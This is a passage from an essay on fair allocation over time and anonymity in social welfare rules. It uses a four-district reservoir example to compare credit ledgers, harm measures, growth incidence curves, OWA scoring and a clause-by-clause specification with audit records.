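In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) call a rule "timepoint-first" if it combines the stakeholders' positions into one score at each moment and then combines the scores over time. They object that such a score does not show who did badly, so a round that is unfair in someone's favour cannot make up for one that is unfair against them. One of their alternatives records how far each person is above or below the average in each round, adds up each person's gaps over time, and penalises the sum of the squared totals. In the first history, the two districts' totals are +7 and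 −7, so the penalty is 98. In the second, each district's gaps cancel, so the penalty is 0.

Checking only the final totals can also miss unfairness along the way. Alamdari and colleagues give another example, in which two countries each receive 40,000 doses of vaccine over four months. One plan supplies the first country for two months and then the second, so the second country has no vaccine for the first two months. The other plan supplies both countries every month. Alamdari and colleagues therefore distinguish fairness at the end from fairness at regular intervals or at every moment.

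Researchers on fair division often look for allocations without envy, in which nobody would rather have someone else's share. For two people and an even number of days fixed in advance, some repeated allocation always eliminates envy by the last day, according to *Perpetually Fair Assignments Via Balanced Sequences of Permutations* (2026). A stricter condition requires that, at every moment, removing one item from the envied share would end the envy. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) cites a proof that this condition can conflict with Pareto optimality. *Minimizing Cumulative Envy in Allocating a Sequence of Items* (2026) instead minimises the envy that builds up over time, which is possible even when no allocation meets the stricter condition.

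Another approach is to record what each party lends. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) describes three parties that pool computing power, each contributing one unit per round. Parties 1 and 2 can use two units in each of three rounds. Party 3 needs nothing until the last round, when it can use six. A rule that maximises the lowest allocation in each round, ignoring earlier rounds, gives them totals of 4, 4 and 1, although each could use 6 overall. Under credit fairness, party 3 earns a credit for each unit it lends. It enters the last round with two credits, which together with its own unit entitle it to the whole pool of three. If the other two split the borrowed units equally, each party finishes with 3.

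Favouring whoever has the lowest total so far can leave a party with less than it would have had alone. Suppose two parties each contribute one unit per round. In the first round, party 1 needs one unit and party 2 needs none. In the second, both want two. Equalising their totals gives party 1 half a unit and party 2 one and a half in the second round, so each ends with 1.5. Party 1 would have had 2 using only its own machines. Credit fairness and Pareto efficiency together prevent this by guaranteeing each party at least what its own contribution would have provided.

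Remembering totals also makes planning harder, because the state has to include them. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, keep the totals from growing without limit by multiplying them by a constant factor below 1 each round. If the factor is 0.9 and nobody can gain more than 10 in a round, a remembered total never exceeds 100. Past losses also count for less over time, and after 22 rounds a loss counts for less than a tenth of its original size.

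Kumar and Yeoh see an advantage in forgetting some past allocations. If Alice uses a service alone for ten rounds before Bob joins, a system that remembers every round may give Bob everything until he catches up, which seems unfair to Alice. But a district that received too little water for ten years has a better claim to catch up than Bob does, because it was there all along. A ledger should therefore record when each stakeholder joined as well as what they received.

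### Whether the present state deserves protection

Defenders of sorted comparison can reply that district 1 has no special claim to its 9. If engineers had laid the pipes differently, F might be the present state, and a rule against losses would then protect district 2's 10. The rule blocks a switch between A and F, whichever is in place. Under A, it would keep district 2 at 2 because district 1 got the better pipes.

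Measures of harm raise the same issue. Beckers and colleagues give each person a default utility. An action harms someone if it leaves them below both their default and what an alternative would have given them, and the amount of harm is the gap to the lower of the two. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a similar definition as a starting point for safety specifications. If the default is each district's present utility, keeping A harms nobody. If the default is 5 for every district, A harms district 2 by 3 points, and C is the least harmful policy because it leaves only district 3 below the default, by 1 point.

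Beckers and colleagues reject inaction as a general default, because a doctor who treated no patients would then harm none. In Billy's case they take everyone's present state of health as the default and conclude that killing him is harmful and leaving him alone is not. That conclusion holds only if a dying patient's default is death. If the default is instead being alive but ill, with a utility of 0.5, denying the five patients his organs harms them by 2.5 in total, while killing Billy harms him by 1. Adding up harms therefore protects Billy less reliably than a rule against killing him.

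Such a rule treats Billy's claim to his body as a right that doesn't depend on the totals. Robert Nozick based his political philosophy on rights and objected to judging justice only by who ends up with what. He wanted the state to protect life, liberty, property and contract but not to redistribute income, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains. Arrow replied that the state and moral obligation still have a role in large redistributions. Billy's right to his organs is compatible with Arrow's reply, since a right to one's organs does not imply a right to one's present share of a public reservoir. District 1's case is stronger if it holds a contract, or if it built hospitals and factories because the operator had promised it water.

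A rule can protect promises without favouritism. Suppose nobody may fall below what the operator promised them. If two districts swap both their utilities and their promises, the same policies remain acceptable, so the rule is impartial in the sense of permutation invariance. It is not anonymous, because swapping the utilities alone may break a promise. Zahedi and Freeman's ledger is similar. They call a mechanism anonymous if relabelling the parties, along with their demands, relabels the allocation, and their own mechanism can meet that condition while still repaying the particular party that lent.

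Compensation could avoid the dispute. The switch from A to F creates gains of 9 points and losses of 8. If districts could transfer utility to one another without waste, district 2 could give seven points to district 1, and district 4 could give one to district 3. The result, (9, 3, 6, 5), is better than A for district 2 and worse for nobody. A rank improvement always raises the total, so full compensation is always possible if transfers waste nothing. Here it becomes impossible if more than a ninth of each transfer is wasted. District 1 is still worse off unless the transfers are actually made, and if they are, Pareto dominance alone justifies the change.

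### Measuring change by rank or by person

Bossert and Dutta measure a change in welfare as the OWA score after the change minus the score before it. With weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the switch from A to F scores 4.5 − 4.4 = 0.1. The measure sorts the two vectors separately, so it doesn't show which people gained or lost. It is useful for judging which of two places improved more. One place improved at least as much as another under every generalized Gini function exactly when the running totals of its rank-by-rank changes are never lower than the other's.

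Bossert and Dutta's anonymity axiom alone does not rule out tracking individuals, because it only requires the measure to stay the same when we relabel people in the same way before and after. For example, adding up the districts' gains and subtracting twice their losses satisfies the axiom and gives the switch to F a score of 9 − 16 = −7. Bossert and Dutta exclude such measures by also requiring every change to be a difference between two levels of welfare, so that a change and its reversal cancel out. Here they don't, because switching back scores 8 − 18 = −10. Anyone who thinks that losses matter in themselves therefore has to reject the idea that welfare change is a difference between two levels.

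*Non-anonymous growth incidence curves, income mobility and social welfare dominance* (Bourguignon, 2011) keeps more information about individuals. An ordinary growth incidence curve shows how fast income grew at each rank, even if different people held that rank at the start and end. The non-anonymous version shows how fast income grew for the people who started at each rank. The following table compares the two for the switch from A to F. It gives changes in points because percentages would depend on where the utility scale puts zero.

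| Rank under A | Change at that rank | Change for the district that started there |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest (district 2) | 0 | +8 |
| Second-lowest (district 4) | 0 | +1 |
| Second-highest (district 3) | 0 | −1 |
| Highest (district 1) | +1 | −7 |

The choice between the ordinary and non-anonymous curves can reverse a conclusion about real policy. Bourguignon cites a simulation of Indonesia's 1997 economic crisis in which the ordinary curve suggested that the crisis had hit the poor hardest, but the non-anonymous curve showed that people who were poor beforehand had done better on average than the rest.

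Bourguignon also proposes tests for ranking one set of changes above another. The least demanding test uses groups of any size made up of the people who started poorest and, within each group, those who had the worst income changes. One set of changes dominates another if its average change is at least as high in every such subgroup. F does not dominate staying with A, because district 1 loses seven points under F and would lose nothing if A continued. No set of changes that makes anyone worse off can dominate leaving everyone where they are.

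A simpler check in the same paper, which Bourguignon presents only as a necessary condition, adds up the changes from the lowest starting rank upwards. For the switch to F the running totals are 8, 9, 8 and 1. All are positive because the gains at the bottom outweigh district 1's loss, so the check does not show that loss. Losses can also be hidden in the curve, because it averages over everyone who started at about the same level. If two people start with the same income and one gains what the other loses, their average change is zero.

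A falling curve doesn't prove that a policy helps the poor either. Berman and Bourguignon, in *Evaluating the Distributive Incidence of Growth Using Cross‐sections and Panels*, separate the curve into a part due to people changing ranks, which always slopes down, and a part due to changes in the distribution's shape. In the reservoir example, swapping districts 1 and 2 produces changes of +7, 0, 0 and −7 from the lowest starting rank to the highest, although the sorted vector stays the same.

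### Limits first, then a weighted average

A specification can protect particular people by removing every policy that breaks a limit and then choosing the remaining policy with the highest OWA. Existing verification methods suit the first step. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) treats harm as a yes-or-no event and proposes a verifier that checks whether its probability stays below a threshold. Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications that combine several linear limits on probabilities, so a specification could include one limit for each person.

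A floor that is the same for everyone is anonymous, because requiring every district to have at least 3 constrains only the lowest entry of the sorted vector. If one policy rank-dominates another, it meets every common floor that the other meets, so no common floor can block the switch from A to F without also ruling out A. A floor based on a district's rights or present position is not anonymous and can block the switch.

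The next table applies both kinds of floor to the five policies, with A as the present state. The OWA scores are 4.4 for A, 3.4 for B, 4.9 for C, 4.4 for D and 4.5 for F.

| Limit | Policies that meet it | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C, D, F | C |
| Every district gets at least 3 | C, D | C |
| District 1 gets at least 6, by contract | A | A |
| District 3 gets at least 7, by law | D | D |
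| No district loses more than 4 points | A, C | C |
| No district loses anything | A | A |
| Every district gets at least 3 and none loses anything | None | None |

In the last row, A leaves district 2 below 3, and every other policy makes district 1 worse off. The specification therefore has to state which limit to relax. If 3 is the least that anyone can live on decently, the common floor should take priority over district 1's present advantage. The operator would then choose between C, which takes four points from district 1, and D, which takes six.

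An operator must apply personal limits before making any sorted comparison. C Lorenz-dominates D, so discarding dominated policies first would leave only C and F. D gives district 3 the 7 points that the law requires, but neither C nor F does. A common floor does not cause this problem, because a dominating policy's minimum is always at least as high as that of the policy it dominates.

### A specification clause by clause

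A specification for the reservoir might contain these clauses:

1. The dam's chance of failing is at most one in a million per year.
2. Nobody's yearly risk of death from the water system exceeds one in 100,000.
3. The hospital receives the water that the law guarantees it.
4. No district loses more than four points from its present utility unless it agrees.
5. No listed group suffers an average loss more than one point above the average for everyone.
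6. Among the policies that meet these limits, the system runs the one with the highest OWA.

For dam failure, anonymity is easy to defend if everyone lives below the dam, because a single failure would affect them all. If only district 4 lies in the flood zone, the clause capping the risk at one in a million limits district 4's risk but not other risks elsewhere. Residents may still accept the clause if that cap is low enough for whoever happens to live there.

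The cap on individual risk is also anonymous, since it limits only the highest risk, whoever bears it. It guards against concentrating danger on a few people. Suppose two policies each cause one expected death a year among a million residents. One exposes everybody to a risk of one in a million, while the other exposes ten people in one street to a risk of one in ten. The cap rules out the second policy. However, it allows the operator to raise one street's risk permanently from one in a million to one in 100,000. Over 50 years that adds up to about one in 2,000, so a limit on lifetime risk would need a record of who has borne the risk so far.

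Anonymity should not apply to the hospital clause, because giving the hospital's water to someone else does not fulfil the duty. Even a minimum on the hospital's own utility may be too weak. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) considers a case in which Alice steals money from Bob but the total effect on his utility is zero, and it still counts the stolen amount as a direct harm. Similarly, an operator could divert the hospital's water and compensate with other services, which would leave the hospital's utility unchanged but break the law. The clause should therefore constrain the hospital's water supply directly.

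Consent also requires knowing which district would lose, because only that district can waive its protection. Districts 2 and 4, which gain from F, cannot consent on behalf of district 1. But if every loss required consent, district 3 could block the switch over a single point and demand most of the gains in return for agreeing. Requiring consent only for losses above a threshold, such as four points, would limit the veto to serious losses. The threshold should apply to the cumulative loss from a fixed date, since otherwise the operator could take four points this year and three the next without consent.

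Detecting group discrimination requires knowing who belongs to which group, which neither the sorted vector nor a list of names shows. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each harm 1,000 people out of 100,000 by one unit. One harms people at random, while the other harms only members of one identifiable group, such as poor African-Americans. People judge the second policy much more harshly. Beckers and colleagues propose adding a penalty when a group's average harm exceeds the overall average by more than a set amount. If all the victims belong to a group of 5,000, that group's average harm is 0.2, compared with 0.01 overall.

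The test covers only groups listed in advance, so it can miss harm to people whom nobody thought of as a group, such as the residents of a mixed middle-class neighbourhood harmed by a new motorway. Beckers and colleagues suggest that the list could include every group of up to five people. This part of the test doesn't require identifying anyone, because the highest average harm in any such group always equals the harm to the single most-harmed person. It protects individuals from extreme harm but would not detect moderate harm to a large minority, so the specification still needs a list of large groups.

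Anonymity is easiest to justify in the last clause, which divides the remaining benefits. If a new reservoir makes extra water available, nobody yet relies on it or holds a right to it, so districts with equal needs and populations have equal claims. Anonymity is harder to justify when the OWA redistributes water that districts already use, but the earlier clauses limit how much any district can lose. If the operator repeats the choice every year, it should apply the OWA to totals over several years, so that the same district does not always come last.

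### Records for auditors

An auditor can calculate the sorted vector from the unsorted one, but not the unsorted vector from the sorted one. Suppose an operator publishes the sorted vector (2, 5, 6, 9) every year for ten years. Any of the four districts could have a total as low as 20 or as high as 90, and about 63 trillion histories fit the published figures. The auditor could use these figures to confirm that every district had at least 2 each year, but not that the operator kept its promise to district 1.

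The record should therefore list each stakeholder's utility by name, along with their previous level, any promises or legal rights, any consent they gave, and the groups they belong to. It should cover the policies that the operator rejected, because harm, as Beckers and colleagues define it, depends on what an alternative would have given. It should also include measurements of what people actually received, since a proof about the world model does not show that the model was right. Bachmann and colleagues hope that formal criteria for collective control will lead to audit metrics that regulators can use, and most of the clauses above would need this information to yield such metrics.

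A detailed record of stakeholders' needs and group memberships could cause harm if it leaked. The operator can publish sorted figures, give only auditors access to the full named record, and let each stakeholder see their own entries. The controller may discount old losses to keep planning manageable, but the auditors' record should keep them in full so that a district that has come last for twenty years can prove it.
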